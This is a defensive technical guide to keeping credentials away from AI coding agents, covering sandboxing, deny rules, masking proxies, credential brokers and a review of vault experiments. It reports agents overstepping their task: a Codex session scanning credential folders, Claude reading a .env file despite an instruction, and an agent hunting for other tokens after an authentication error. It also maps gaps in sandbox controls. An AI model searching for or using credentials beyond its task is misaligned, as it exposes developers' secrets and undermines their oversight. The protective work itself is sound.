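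Grith also recorded an agent trying to access credential files unrelated to its task. Grith's *Wait* describes a Codex session, run with approvals and the sandbox turned off, that was supposed to investigate a networking bug in one repository. In four and a half minutes, code running inside Codex's process tree made 2,090 file and directory operations that Grith's filters flagged, including some on AWS, SSH and GnuPG folders. Grith's product held back the operations on real credential stores.

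The log contained only operations that had triggered a filter. Grith emphasizes that all 707 folders in it had a secret-sounding word in their paths, but a broad search through the disk would have produced the same result. Of the 2,090 operations, 2,063 were false alarms, such as build files with "token" in the name. Grith acknowledges that the search could have been targeted or broad, and did not establish why Codex searched there. Removing environment variables would have made no difference in either case, because the code was opening files and no scrubbed subprocess was involved.

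### Sockets

Programs on one machine can communicate through a Unix socket, which usually has a path, like a file. SSH_AUTH_SOCK contains the path of ssh-agent's socket. Deleting the variable stops git and ssh from finding the agent automatically, which prevents some accidental use.

ssh-agent keeps listening on its socket after SSH_AUTH_SOCK is removed from a command's environment. When a process tries to connect, the kernel checks the socket's permissions, not whether the process has the variable. Other processes still have the socket's path in their environments, and a startup file may set the variable again. Turning off ssh-agent's dumpable attribute protects the keys in its memory, but a command can still request a signature through the socket without reading them.

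Blocking the socket closes the gap. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox can do this only with a seccomp filter, an optional component that restricts the requests a program can make to the kernel. The sandbox starts even without the filter, so a developer can have the sandbox on and still leave sockets open. The /sandbox panel shows whether the filter is missing.

On WSL2, the same filter determines whether a sandboxed command can start a Windows program, because WSL passes such requests to Windows through a socket. Setting allowAllUnixSockets restores access to every socket, including the one WSL uses for these requests.

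If the developer blocks the ssh-agent socket, git on Linux can still connect over SSH from inside the sandbox, but it has to read the key file. A command that can read the file can also copy the key, whereas ssh-agent only lets a command use it. If the developer blocks ~/.ssh as well, git over SSH stops working and the remote has to use HTTPS. On macOS, git over SSH fails inside the sandbox anyway. A developer who wants to keep ssh-agent available can have it ask for confirmation before each use of a key, although this soon becomes tiresome.

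The Docker socket is more dangerous. Anthropic warns that access to it effectively grants access to the host system. Docker's background service starts containers on request and can give them access to the machine's files, so a command that controls the service isn't limited by its own sandbox. The docker tool can find the default socket without an environment variable, so scrubbing DOCKER_HOST wouldn't remove this access.

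Developers who use Docker with Claude Code's sandbox have to exclude Docker commands from the sandbox. A narrow exclusion, such as "docker compose *", is better than one for all of Docker, but an agent that can edit the project's Compose file can still change what runs outside the sandbox. For an agent that needs Docker regularly, a virtual machine with its own Docker service is a stronger boundary, because the agent then controls only the containers in that machine.

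### Logged-in tools and keychains

A tool that has its own login doesn't need a variable from the developer's shell. Removing GITHUB_TOKEN, for example, doesn't log gh out. On macOS, gh, gcloud and terraform may fail inside the sandbox because they can't verify encrypted connections there. Anthropic suggests excluding them from the sandbox, and notes that an excluded tool runs with the developer's full access and its stored credentials. This workaround removes the sandbox from tools that can change a cloud account or a repository. A separate login with fewer permissions would limit the damage they could do.

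MCP servers have their own logins too. In its March trace, Grith found that Claude Code had started the Gmail and Google Calendar servers configured on the test machine, although the task was to validate user input. There is no evidence that Claude used them. Disabling servers a project doesn't need is simple and keeps the agent from reaching them or their logins.

System keychains are harder to separate from the rest of a developer's session. On many Linux desktops, gnome-keyring stores passwords and keys, and programs contact it through D-Bus, a message system that also uses a socket. Claude Code opened the environ files of three gnome-keyring processes, among others. Grith points out that these files contain the D-Bus address but not the stored secrets. As with SSH, deleting the address from a command's environment leaves gnome-keyring running. Blocking sockets helps, but a separate user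 account or a virtual machine isolates the command better, because the developer's unlocked keychain isn't part of that session.

macOS has a related route through Apple Events, which let one application control another. Claude Code's sandbox blocks them by default. If a developer allows them so that browser logins work, a sandboxed command can launch other applications outside the sandbox, where they may already be logged in.

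A developer can isolate the whole harness instead of closing these routes one at a time. According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, its sandbox runtime, containers and virtual machines all isolate file tools, hooks and MCP servers as well as shell commands. The runtime is the lightest option, but it runs on the developer's own machine, where existing logins remain available unless the configuration blocks them. A new container or virtual machine has only the credentials that someone puts in it or shares from the host.

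### Cloud metadata and local services

On a cloud server, a command may be able to get credentials without using a file, a socket or an environment variable. Cloud platforms can give a machine an identity with its own permissions. Programs on the machine request short-lived credentials from a metadata endpoint, a network address that the platform provides. This is usually an improvement because the software doesn't need a stored password, but by default any process that can reach the address may be able to request the same credentials.

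Claude Code's sandbox proxy refuses a hostname that resolves only to local addresses, including the common metadata address. Anthropic added this check in version 2.1.284. It covers only hostnames, so access to numeric addresses depends on the allowed domains and permission mode. The proxy also skips the check for traffic it forwards through a company's own proxy. On a server with a powerful identity, it is therefore safer to turn on the strict allowlist and also block the metadata address in the network configuration. The machine identity should have only the permissions the server needs, because commands outside the sandbox don't go through the proxy.

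The sandbox's network limits can also protect a database whose password survived scrubbing. Most database drivers ignore the sandbox's proxy settings and try to connect directly, which fails even if the developer has allowed the host. A command with the staging password in DATABASE_URL therefore usually cannot use it from inside the sandbox.

The same limit applies to the harmless test database on the developer's laptop. On Linux, each sandboxed command has a private localhost, so it can't connect directly to a PostgreSQL server running outside the sandbox. Anthropic suggests letting the script that needs the database run outside the sandbox, but the script then has full access, and Claude can edit it if it is in the project folder. A test script that starts its own temporary database inside the sandbox avoids this. On macOS, the allowLocalBinding setting makes the laptop's database reachable,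 along with every other service on localhost, including any that don't require a password.

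## Blocking reads of configuration and credential files

Many of the credentials that remain after environment variables are scrubbed are in files, such as the project's .env file or ~/.aws/credentials. A developer can ask the agent not to open these files, list them in an ignore file, write a permission rule for the harness, block reads through the operating system, or keep the files off the machine. These controls differ mainly in what enforces them, which matters because a test script, or any third-party package it loads, can also open the files.

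The table shows what each control does for a .env file in a project where Claude Code is running.

| Control | What enforces it | Claude uses the Read tool | Claude runs cat | A script or dependency opens the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in CLAUDE.md | The model's compliance | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | Succeeds |
| .claudeignore file | Nothing | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
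| Read deny rule | The harness | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Sandbox read block | The operating system | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Deny rule and sandbox together | Both | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| No such file on the machine | Nothing needs to | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The sandbox rows apply only when the command runs inside the sandbox. If the developer installs a malicious package from their own terminal, only the last row helps.

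### Instructions and ignore files

An instruction file is part of the prompt. Anthropic explains that instructions shape what Claude tries to do but don't change what Claude Code allows. Even if the model always obeyed an instruction not to read a credential file, a test runner could still read it, because the prompt doesn't control the test runner.

In April 2026, a developer using Claude through the Cursor editor found that it had read a .env file, although the project's AGENTS.md contained a specific instruction not to. This single case doesn't show how often such reads happen. The published account doesn't include the model version or the task. It doesn't establish that the harness had loaded AGENTS.md, so the model may never have received the instruction.

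There doesn't seem to be a controlled test of how often models follow an instruction not to read .env files. Such a test would run the same tasks many times, with and without the instruction, and count how often the agent opened a planted .env file. It should include tasks that fail without a value from the file, since those give the agent the most reason to open it. Current models probably obey most of the time, so the instruction is worth adding to CLAUDE.md, especially with a note on where to find test values, but it shouldn't be the only thing protecting a production password.

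Anthropic says that a .claudeignore file has no effect in Claude Code, so its entries need to go into permission rules instead. The ignore file may be worse than a plain instruction because it looks more like a technical control, and a developer who has listed .env there has good reason to think that .env is safe.

### Permission rules

Slides from UT Austin distinguish what an agent can access from when it must ask for permission. Claude Code's permission rules cover both, since a deny rule forbids an action and an ask rule requires the developer's approval. The harness checks these rules before it runs a tool, so they don't depend on the model following instructions.

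The rule Read(.env) stops the Read tool from opening any .env file in the current folder or below it. Claude Code also leaves matching files out of search results, refuses to edit them and ignores them if the developer mentions them in a prompt. The rule also covers links to these files from elsewhere in the project, because Claude Code checks both the link and its target. Deny rules apply in every permission mode, including the one that skips all prompts, and allow rules can't make exceptions to them.

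Claude Code also applies these rules to shell commands that it recognizes as reading a named file, such as cat, head and sed. It doesn't apply them to a Python script that opens the file itself, or to a recursive text search that never names the file. The search is more likely to expose a secret by accident. An agent looking for where the application uses DATABASE_URL might search the whole project for that name, and the results could include the line in .env with the password. Claude Code treats grep as read-only and normally runs it without asking, so neither the rules nor a permission prompt would prevent this.

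A small mistake in the path can also make a rule useless. In a Read rule, an absolute path must start with two slashes. Read(/secrets/**) in a developer's personal settings protects a folder inside ~/.claude, not the project's secrets folder. The sandbox's path lists use one slash for absolute paths, so copying a path between a Read rule and a sandbox list can change its meaning.

Deny rules also depend on the harness to enforce them. In Claude Code, a mod (a plugin that runs its own code inside the harness) can approve a read that a deny rule refuses, unless the machine has organization-managed settings or the session uses a Team or Enterprise login. Purdue University's computing center, RCAC, once published settings files for five harnesses and described them as enforced on its clusters. According to RCAC's *Harness Settings (Retired)*, it dropped the policy after testing because users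 install and configure their own harnesses, which a system-wide file doesn't reliably control.

### The sandbox's file policy

Claude Code's sandbox restricts only shell commands and the processes they start. The Read tool, hooks and local MCP servers run outside it, as do less obvious helpers such as language servers and the command that draws the status line. University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* says the most common mistake is to assume that the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads.

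The sandbox is also off by default. When it is on, according to Anthropic, the default policy lets commands write only to the project and a few other folders but read nearly the whole computer, including credential files. The policy probably allows such broad reading because ordinary commands need programs and libraries from all over the disk. The sandbox has no built-in list of credential files to block, so the developer has to write one.

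Suppose the web application is in ~/code/shop. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* gives a configuration that blocks the home directory and re-opens the project:

```
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/"],
      "allowRead": ["."]
    }
  }
}
```

This belongs in the project's `.claude/settings.json`, where `.` means the project folder. In the developer's personal settings, `.` would mean `~/.claude`, so commands couldn't read the project.

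A sandboxed command can no longer read ~/.aws/credentials or the SSH keys. It can still read ~/code/shop/.env, because that file is inside the folder that the second list re-opens. The Read tool can still open all of these files, although Claude Code may ask first about the ones outside the project. A stricter version closes these gaps:

```
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": [
      "Read(.env)",
      "Read(.env.local)",
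      "Read(~/.aws/**)",
      "Read(~/.ssh/**)"
    ]
  },
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/", "./.env", "./.env.local"],
      "allowRead": ["."]
    }
  }
}
```

Claude Code adds every Read deny rule to the sandbox's denyRead list, so Read(.env) should also cover sandboxed commands. However, a denyRead entry has no effect on the Read tool. The two exact .env paths in denyRead are a backup, because the sandbox supports wildcards in fewer places on Linux than on macOS. The file .env.local needs its own entry because .env doesn't match it. A pattern such as .env.* would match it, but would also block the .env.example template, which the agent may need.

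| Attempted read | Sandbox on, no lists | Home blocked, project re-opened | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A command reads ~/.aws/credentials | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| The Read tool opens ~/.aws/credentials | Succeeds, perhaps after a prompt | Succeeds, perhaps after a prompt | Fails |
| A command reads the project's .env | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| The Read tool opens the project's .env | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
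| A local MCP server reads either file | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The stricter version works only if a block on .env takes precedence over permission to read the folder around it. Anthropic now says it does, because the rule with the narrower path applies. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote in its documentation that allowRead always took precedence, and the University of Vermont repeats this in its August guidance. On macOS, versions before 2.1.236 allowed reads of a file that a wildcard had blocked if the file was inside an allowed folder. Testing the configuration on the installed version is therefore worthwhile. A safe test is to replace .env with a file containing a made-up value and ask Claude to read it, once with the Read tool and once from a script.

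Blocking .env will break any test that loads it, and a retry outside the sandbox would let the script open the file. If the developer has permanently approved the command, for example with a rule for everything that starts with "npm run", Claude Code approves the retry without a prompt. The allowUnsandboxedCommands line turns off these retries. The tests still need a database address, which the developer can supply through an environment variable with a harmless value.

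A newer setting, blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories, replaces most of these lists. It stops the Read tool and Claude's search tools from accessing any path outside the project. Deny rules can't easily do this, because if a rule blocks the whole home directory, an exception can't re-open a project inside it. If the sandbox is on, commands also lose access to the home directory and to places such as mounted drives. Git's configuration files stay readable because git needs the developer's name and settings. A developer who keeps a token in one of these files has to block that file separately. The setting doesn't protect the project's own .env file, which still needs a deny rule.

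### How Apache Magpie handles the GitHub token

Blocking credential files is harder when the agent needs a tool that reads one. Apache Magpie, a set of tools for maintaining software projects with agents, has a detailed solution for GitHub's command-line tool, gh. Magpie is the reference implementation of Potiuk's proposal, and its users handle reports of vulnerabilities that are not yet public.

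Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* combines most of the controls above. A wrapper starts Claude Code with only a short list of environment variables, the sandbox blocks the home directory, and permission rules deny the Read tool access to folders such as ~/.aws and ~/.ssh and to .env files anywhere on the disk. (The settings also remove ten named credential variables from sandboxed commands.)

The design that Potiuk proposed let sandboxed commands read gh's token file, so any of them could have copied the token. The current settings deny the file to these commands as well as to the Read tool, and gh runs outside the sandbox, where it can reach its own login. Four examples show how the rules work together:

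- **gh pr view** runs outside the sandbox, reads its login and prints the pull request. It needs no approval.
- **gh pr create** also runs outside the sandbox, but an ask rule makes Claude Code get the developer's approval first.
- **gh auth token** would print the token, so a deny rule refuses it.
- **A Python script** that tries to open the token file runs inside the sandbox, where the read fails.

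The rules for gh match the text of a command, which is usually a weak basis for security. Apache Magpie calls such patterns advisory, because the same program can run under its full path or from inside a script. The weakness does less harm here because Claude Code also matches text to decide which commands run outside the sandbox. A gh call that uses a full path or runs inside a script therefore stays in the sandbox, where gh can't reach its login. But the deny rules still have to cover every way gh can display its token, including options on subcommands that look harmless.

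The design also doesn't limit what gh does once it has logged in. The developer has to catch an unwanted merge or deletion when asked to approve it, which works only if approval requests are rare enough to read. Magpie once had a single ask rule for all gh commands, with allow rules meant to exempt the harmless ones. Ask rules take precedence over allow rules, so Claude Code requested approval even to read an issue. Potiuk estimates that checking thirty issue trackers could produce a hundred prompts. Magpie's ask rules now individually list the commands that change something.

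Similarly, neither the Read tool nor sandboxed commands can open a Gmail token. A local MCP server, which runs outside the sandbox, uses the token to write drafts.

The folders that Magpie re-opens are a weaker point. Sandboxed commands can read ~/.gnupg, because signing a commit requires it, and ~/.cache, where development tools keep downloads and logs. They could therefore read a private signing key stored in ~/.gnupg, although a passphrase often protects it. Magpie's optional support for hardware keys avoids this by keeping the private key on a separate device. GitGuardian thought tool caches were one of the places that held extra copies of the stolen secrets.

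A blocked read can also look like a missing file. When a command in Magpie's sandbox tries to open ~/.aws/credentials, it gets "No such file or directory" on Linux and "Operation not permitted" on macOS. An agent on Linux could reasonably conclude that the developer has never logged in to AWS and start explaining how to do so. A line in CLAUDE.md saying that the sandbox hides these files would prevent some confusion.

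### Codex's file rules

Codex's environment policy doesn't stop it from reading a .env file as text, as *Codex CLI Secrets Defence* points out. To prevent this, OpenAI has introduced permission profiles, which were still in beta in July 2026. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a profile as a named set of file and network rules, with each path set to "read", "write" or "deny". The following profile combines two of its examples:

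```
default_permissions = "workspace-only"

[permissions.workspace-only]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.workspace-only.filesystem]
":root" = "deny"
":minimal" = "read"
glob_scan_max_depth = 3

[permissions.workspace-only.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"**/*.env" = "deny"
"**/.env.local" = "deny"
```

The profile starts from a built-in one that lets commands edit the project. It then denies access to the rest of the disk, except for the system files that common tools need, and also denies access to the .env files inside the project. As in Claude Code, the entry with the more specific path applies. If two entries name the same path, "deny" takes precedence.

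The operating system enforces the profile, so a script that Codex runs can't read .env either. Codex also reads files mostly by running shell commands, so one set of rules covers most of its file reads, whereas Claude Code's Read tool needs its own rules. Separate controls apply to MCP servers and to commands that the developer has approved to run with more access.

If the sandbox can't enforce a profile, Codex doesn't run the command. This seems a better default than Claude Code's, which is to run commands without a sandbox if the sandbox can't start. Profiles also work on native Windows, where Claude Code has no sandbox.

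The profile can still fail to protect a file in two ways. On Linux and Windows, Codex searches for files that match a pattern before it starts the sandbox, and `glob_scan_max_depth` limits how many folder levels it searches. A depth limit of three could miss a `.env` file in a large repository with many packages. The search might also miss a file created after it runs.

Codex also ignores the profile and uses its older sandbox settings if any file it loads contains `sandbox_mode`, or if the developer starts it with the `--sandbox` option. A correct rule for `.env` could therefore do nothing because of a line written months earlier. An organization can prevent this by managing which profiles are allowed. *Codex CLI Secrets Defence*, an unofficial guide, recommends a `deny_read` list in a block called `sandbox`, which is not the syntax that OpenAI documents for profiles. It also suggests putting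 deny rules in `AGENTS.md`, where they would only be instructions.

### Keeping the file off the machine

All of these rules depend on listing the right paths and running the right version of the harness. Keeping live credentials off the machine avoids both dependencies. For application settings, this often means keeping only test values in .env, but a developer may need a live key just to run the application, because smaller outside services may have no test mode and imitating them well takes time.

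As a compromise, the password manager 1Password can present a virtual .env file in the project folder without writing its contents to disk. When a program tries to open the file, 1Password prompts the developer to authorize it. The developer can refuse if Claude is only searching the folder, or accept if they have just asked for a test run.

This protects well against a forgotten file and against a package that searches for secrets overnight. It is less reliable during a busy session, because the developer has to judge which program made each request and why. If Claude starts the application and the developer approves its request, the application receives the real values, and Claude receives whatever the application prints.

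## Keeping the real credential outside the agent's environment

Some tasks need a live credential. For example, an agent needs a valid GitHub token to open a pull request for a bug fix. If the harness scrubs GITHUB_TOKEN, the agent can't finish the task, but if the harness passes the token on, every command the agent runs can read it.

The agent's environment doesn't need to contain the token, because another program can add it to a request after the request leaves that environment. A credential broker is a trusted service outside the agent's environment that authenticates requests this way. Masking works similarly but also puts a placeholder where the command expects a credential, so ordinary tools work without changes. Two other arrangements limit how long a credential is available.

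| Arrangement | What commands can read while the agent works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | A placeholder | The proxy has to decrypt and edit each request |
| Credential broker | Nothing, or a key that only the broker accepts | Somebody has to run and protect the broker |
| Setup-only secret | Nothing, unless setup saved a copy | The agent's own commands can't authenticate |
| Short-lived credential | A real credential | A thief can normally use it until it expires |

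### One GitHub request through masking

Suppose a developer on Linux has turned on Claude Code's sandbox, masked the variable GH_TOKEN and named api.github.com as the only host that may receive the token. The agent runs `gh pr create` to open a pull request.

1. Before the command starts, Claude Code sets GH_TOKEN to a placeholder for that session, which Anthropic calls the sentinel.
2. gh reads the variable and puts the placeholder in the request's authorization header, just as it would with a real token.
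3. The sandbox has no direct route to the network, so gh sends the request to a proxy that Claude Code runs on the same machine, outside the sandbox.
4. The proxy checks that api.github.com is among the domains the developer allows and among the hosts that may receive this token.
5. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token and sends the request to GitHub over an encrypted connection.
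6. GitHub opens the pull request, and the proxy passes the reply back to gh, which prints the address.

If the agent lists its environment, or runs a script with a forgotten debug statement, only the placeholder enters the context and the transcript. A malicious package that copies the environment also gets the placeholder, which is useless elsewhere because only the proxy on the developer's machine can replace it with the token. If the package sends the placeholder to another host, the proxy either refuses the connection or leaves the placeholder unchanged.

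The substitution applies to outgoing requests, so the command can still read any secret that a service puts in its reply. Masking is therefore a poor fit for a cloud key that can create further keys, since the service would return each new key in plain text.

Masking applies only to sandboxed commands, so gh would receive the real token when run outside the sandbox, as developers often have to do on macOS.

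### Three conditions in Claude Code

The first condition is that the proxy must be able to decrypt requests. HTTPS uses TLS to encrypt a request all the way from the program to the server, so an ordinary proxy can read the server's name but not the header containing the placeholder. An experimental setting, `network.tlsTerminate`, makes Claude Code's proxy decrypt each request, edit it and encrypt it again for the server. Without this setting, the placeholder reaches GitHub unchanged and authentication fails, but no secret is exposed. Running `claude doctor` in a terminal shows a warning if the setting is missing.

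The destination must also be on the list of domains that sandboxed commands may reach and, if the developer has set one, on `injectHosts`, the list of hosts that may receive a particular credential. Without `injectHosts`, the proxy supplies the credential to every allowed domain that a command sends the placeholder to. A developer who has allowed a dozen domains for downloading packages would then be trusting all twelve with the token, including any that log or display the requests they receive. Naming the hosts for every credential limits this exposure.

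Finally, Claude Code accepts masking entries only from the developer's own settings, an administrator's managed settings, or a command-line flag, and ignores any in a repository's settings files. Otherwise, somebody could publish a repository whose settings made the proxy send users' GitHub tokens to a server the author chose. A repository can still deny a variable, and denial takes precedence over masking, so a repository can stop a masked token from working but can't redirect it.

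Masking replaces a variable's whole value by default. For a structured value such as DATABASE_URL, the developer can mark the part to replace, so programs can still parse the address. This hides the password, but most database drivers bypass the proxy, so the command usually can't log in.

### Why AWS requests need a new signature

A proxy can swap in the real GitHub token because the token travels in the request, but Amazon's secret key is never sent. The program uses the key to compute a signature over the request's contents, and AWS repeats the calculation to check that the signature matches. If a command signs the request with a placeholder key, the signature is wrong, and the proxy has to compute a new one with the real key.

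Claude Code's proxy has been able to do this since version 2.1.221. It recognizes the request by the placeholder for the access key ID, which, unlike the secret key, is sent with the request. The developer therefore has to mask both AWS_ACCESS_KEY_ID and AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY. If only the secret is masked, the request carries a real ID and an invalid signature, so the proxy doesn't recognize it and AWS rejects it.

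The proxy can't recompute signatures for streaming uploads, presigned URLs (links containing a signature that lets someone without a key fetch a file), or requests that use a variant called SigV4A. If a command signs one of these with a masked key, the proxy blocks the request. The test that uploads a file to Amazon's storage could therefore pass with a small file and fail with a large one, if the upload library switches to streaming. An optional setting forwards these requests, but only so that the program receives AWS's own error message.

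### Masked files and patterns that match nothing

gh can also read its token from a file, `~/.config/gh/hosts.yml`. On Linux and WSL2, Claude Code can show sandboxed commands a copy of this file with a placeholder in it. The developer supplies a pattern that identifies the token, and gh can still parse the rest. On macOS, Claude Code makes no such copy. It blocks the file, so gh can't log in with it from inside the sandbox.

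If the pattern matches nothing, the default on Linux is to skip the entry, which leaves the real file readable. Anthropic chose this for credentials that may be absent, such as a login the developer hasn't created yet. But the pattern can also fail to match because of a typo, or because an update to gh has changed the file's layout. The developer may not notice, because gh reads the real token and works normally. Setting `onExtractNoMatch` to "deny" blocks the file instead, and the resulting login failure shows that the pattern needs fixing.

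Claude Code can't safely mask a directory, a wildcard path, a file over 8 MiB or a file that isn't UTF-8 text, so it blocks them instead.

Anthropic suggests checking that masking works by asking Claude to print the file from a sandboxed command. If masking has failed, this puts the real token in the context, so it is better to test first with a made-up token in the file.

The Read tool would still open the original file. A Read deny rule prevents that, but it also applies to sandboxed commands, so it might hide the placeholder copy from gh. It is simpler to mask the GH_TOKEN environment variable and block the file completely, since gh uses the variable when it is set.

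### Credential brokers

With masking, the real token is still on the developer's laptop. A broker can keep it off the laptop, or at least outside the container or virtual machine that runs the agent. For such deployments, Anthropic recommends a proxy that logs outgoing requests, limits their destinations and adds credentials to them.

The model's API key is the easiest credential to move out of the agent's environment. ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL can point Claude Code to a broker, which receives each model request unencrypted, adds the key and forwards the request to Anthropic. The harness then doesn't need ANTHROPIC_API_KEY, so other processes in the container can't find the key in the harness's starting environment.

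Requests to GitHub and most other services reach the broker encrypted, so the broker has to decrypt them, and the container has to trust the broker's certificate. Some programs, including Node.js's `fetch` function by default, ignore the variables that direct traffic to a proxy, so their traffic has to be redirected at the network level.

A custom tool avoids the decryption. For example, an MCP server inside the container can accept a git command from the agent and forward it to a program on the host, which logs in to the remote repository. The developer has to write or find a tool for each service, but the tool can be much narrower than the service's full API. It might let the agent open a pull request but not delete a repository.

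OpenAI also recommends a broker for agents that run in a sandbox. Its *Sandbox security* advises developers to store long-lived credentials in a secrets manager, but warns that injecting a stored secret into the environment still exposes it to code the agent writes. One key remains readable in this design because the executor, the program that connects the sandbox to OpenAI's service, needs it in CODEX_API_KEY. That key only allows connecting environments, so a command that reads it can do little with it.

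1Password's MCP server for Codex lets the agent create a set of variables and list their names, but doesn't return their values. SiliconANGLE's *1Password extends OpenAI collaboration with Codex MCP server for just-in-time credential access* (2026) reports that the values never appear in code, terminals or the model's context. This can't be true of every program, because the application receives the real values and may print them, as it can with 1Password's virtual .env file.

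A broker also puts many credentials in one place. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In June 2024, the company disclosed unauthorized access to secrets that users had stored for applications hosted there, and advised affected users to replace them, though the disclosure doesn't establish that the intruder took or used every secret. The risk of such an incident means that the operator of a broker needs a quick way to replace every credential in it.

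### The GitHub proxy in Claude Code's cloud sessions

The GitHub proxy in Anthropic's hosted sessions is a broker for a single service. The git program on the session's virtual machine logs in to the proxy with a limited credential. When the agent pushes a commit, the proxy verifies this credential and, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), inspects the push, for example to make sure that it goes only to the configured branch. If both checks pass, the proxy attaches the user's real GitHub token and forwards the push.

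In a cloud session, the proxy checks what some requests do as well as where they go. It refuses a push to the main branch even if the user's token would allow it, while fetching code and working with pull requests continue as normal. With masking on a laptop, any request to api.github.com can carry the token, whether it pushes to main or to a working branch.

gh works with the placeholder that such a session puts in GITHUB_TOKEN, but a script that passes the variable to some other service fails. The limit on repositories can also cause surprising errors. A setup script that downloads a release file from a repository outside the session gets a 403 response, even when the environment's network settings allow GitHub.

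Anthropic's GitHub proxy is independent of those settings, so GitHub operations still work when a developer cuts off the web by setting network access to "None". The agent can still send text out of the session in a commit or a comment, and anyone can read that text if the repository is public.

Anthropic used to have no equivalent for other services and told users to keep credentials out of cloud environments, so developers had to either expose a key or do without it there. By December 2026, it had added "network secrets", which sessions can use without seeing them.

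### Secrets that exist only during setup

The version of Codex cloud that OpenAI documented in spring 2026 split each task into a setup phase, in which scripts used internet access to install software, and an agent phase, which was offline by default. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* distinguishes environment variables, which last for the whole task, from secrets, which only setup scripts receive.

Removing the credential after setup suits a token for downloading private packages. The setup script uses the token once and the packages stay on the disk, so the agent never needs to log in to the registry. The agent can't misuse the token because it has been removed, and no proxy has to decrypt anything.

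Removing secrets after setup doesn't work when the agent's task itself needs authentication. In the forum thread *Codex best practices for persistent secrets*, a developer explains that their Python code calls several language models whenever it runs, so Codex needs the API keys for as long as the container is running. Storing the keys in environment variables keeps them available, but also lets the agent's commands read them.

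The separation also depends on setup leaving no copy of the secret behind. Setup scripts run in their own shell, so variables they export don't persist. OpenAI suggests writing variables to `~/.bashrc` to keep them, but a developer who did this with a secret would make it available to the agent again. A package manager might also leave a secret behind by saving a login file during installation.

Such a copy could also reach other tasks. Codex saved the container's state after setup and reused it for up to 12 hours. On Business and Enterprise plans, everyone with access to the environment shared this saved state. Changing a secret cleared the saved state automatically. A setup script could reduce the risk by deleting any login files before it finished.

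*Meet the all new Codex Cloud* (VeitB, 2026) announced a new version on September 30, with reusable environments that already contain the repository, dependencies, scripts and settings. The announcement doesn't mention secrets. Leftover files matter more when environments are reused, so anyone moving to the new version should check how it treats secrets before assuming the two-phase rule still holds. To test this, a developer can add a made-up secret to the environment and ask Codex whether a variable with that name exists.

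### Short-lived credentials

A credential can also expire soon after the task. This doesn't hide it from the agent, but it makes the copies that agents leave in transcripts, scripts and settings files less useful. Most of the leaked keys that GitGuardian retested after several years still worked, whereas a one-hour token would have expired long before then.

Expiry does little against immediate misuse, because an agent or a malicious package can delete a storage bucket or copy a private repository within minutes of receiving a token. A credential that is too short-lived may also expire in the middle of a long task, causing an authentication error. One of Anthropic's agents began searching for other tokens after it met an authentication error.

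Short-lived credentials have to be renewed, and whatever renews them needs lasting access, so it makes sense to combine short lifetimes with a broker. Edka, a small hosting company, describes such a setup in *Codex Environments*. The long-lived Codex login stays outside the container that holds the agent's workspace, and a proxy uses short-lived access tokens instead of that login. Edka also limits the GitHub token to one repository, with write access to its contents and pull requests.

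Ganesan also proposes binding credentials to a key, so that an access token works only with a private key in the machine's security hardware. A thief who copied the token to another computer couldn't use it. Each service gets a separate key, and in a cloud session the credentials last for a single task. The harness, not the model, determines which service a request is for, so injected text can't make the agent log in to an impostor.

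Ganesan hasn't built a full version, and the security analysis is informal. On laptops, the hardware can prevent the key from being copied, but most desktop operating systems can't prove which program requested a signature. Malicious code running under the developer's account might therefore get a request signed without holding the key.

### Corvic's experiments

There is some direct evidence that a broker can keep a credential out of an agent's reach. Kenney and colleagues, who work for Corvic AI, tested the company's Corvic Security Vault in their own account on September 27, 2026. The vault stores each credential in a "connector" with the host that may receive it. Code that an agent runs gets only the connector's identifier, and the vault adds the credential to requests for that host.

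They ran two experiments in the product's Python sandbox, one with a connector for FRED, an economic data service, and the other with a connector for GitHub. They wrote down the expected outcome of each of the 16 checks beforehand, and all 16 had the expected security outcome.

The GitHub experiment gives the clearest result. The code requested the account's user details without supplying a token, and it found no authorization header in the request it had prepared. GitHub still returned the details, so the vault must have added the credential. The environment's 20 variables contained nothing that looked like a credential, and none of the 12 usual credential files existed.

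Kenney and colleagues also checked whether the vault sent credentials to the wrong place. They called echo services, which return whatever they receive, and none of the replies contained a credential. A request to OpenAI's API failed for lack of authentication even with the GitHub connector attached. Requests to two cloud metadata addresses timed out after six seconds, which suggests the sandbox couldn't obtain a machine identity, though a timeout doesn't prove this.

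One of the two connectors, the one for FRED, failed to authenticate. FRED requires its key as a parameter in the web address, but the connector had stored it as an authorization header. No secret leaked, and all 16 security checks passed. Kenney and colleagues counted this separately as a functional failure.

This failure also weakens the other results from the FRED experiment. Finding no credential at an echo service is most informative when the same connector has been shown to send one to its proper host, and only the GitHub connector was shown to do so. The search for secrets also relied partly on known prefixes of common token formats. A FRED key is a plain string of letters and digits, so a prefix search would probably have missed it.

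Sixteen checks on two connectors can show that the boundary worked in those cases, but not how often it fails. Kenney and colleagues didn't test redirects, OAuth login renewal or a compromised destination, and they didn't try to manipulate an agent. They say the most valuable next step is to run an established prompt-injection benchmark against the vault.

The authors estimated how much the vault reduces eight threats by rating each threat's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two. These scores are their judgments, not measurements.

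| Threat | Score without the vault | Score with the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Credential found in the agent's environment | 20 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Over-privileged connector | 20 | 15 |

The direction of the score changes is plausible even if the numbers are rough. The vault removes most opportunities to copy a secret, so the first two scores fall sharply. An over-privileged connector keeps all its permissions, so its score barely changes. The drop from 25 to 12 for indirect prompt injection is harder to accept, because no experiment tested it and an attacker who can't steal the hidden token may only need to get the agent to use it.

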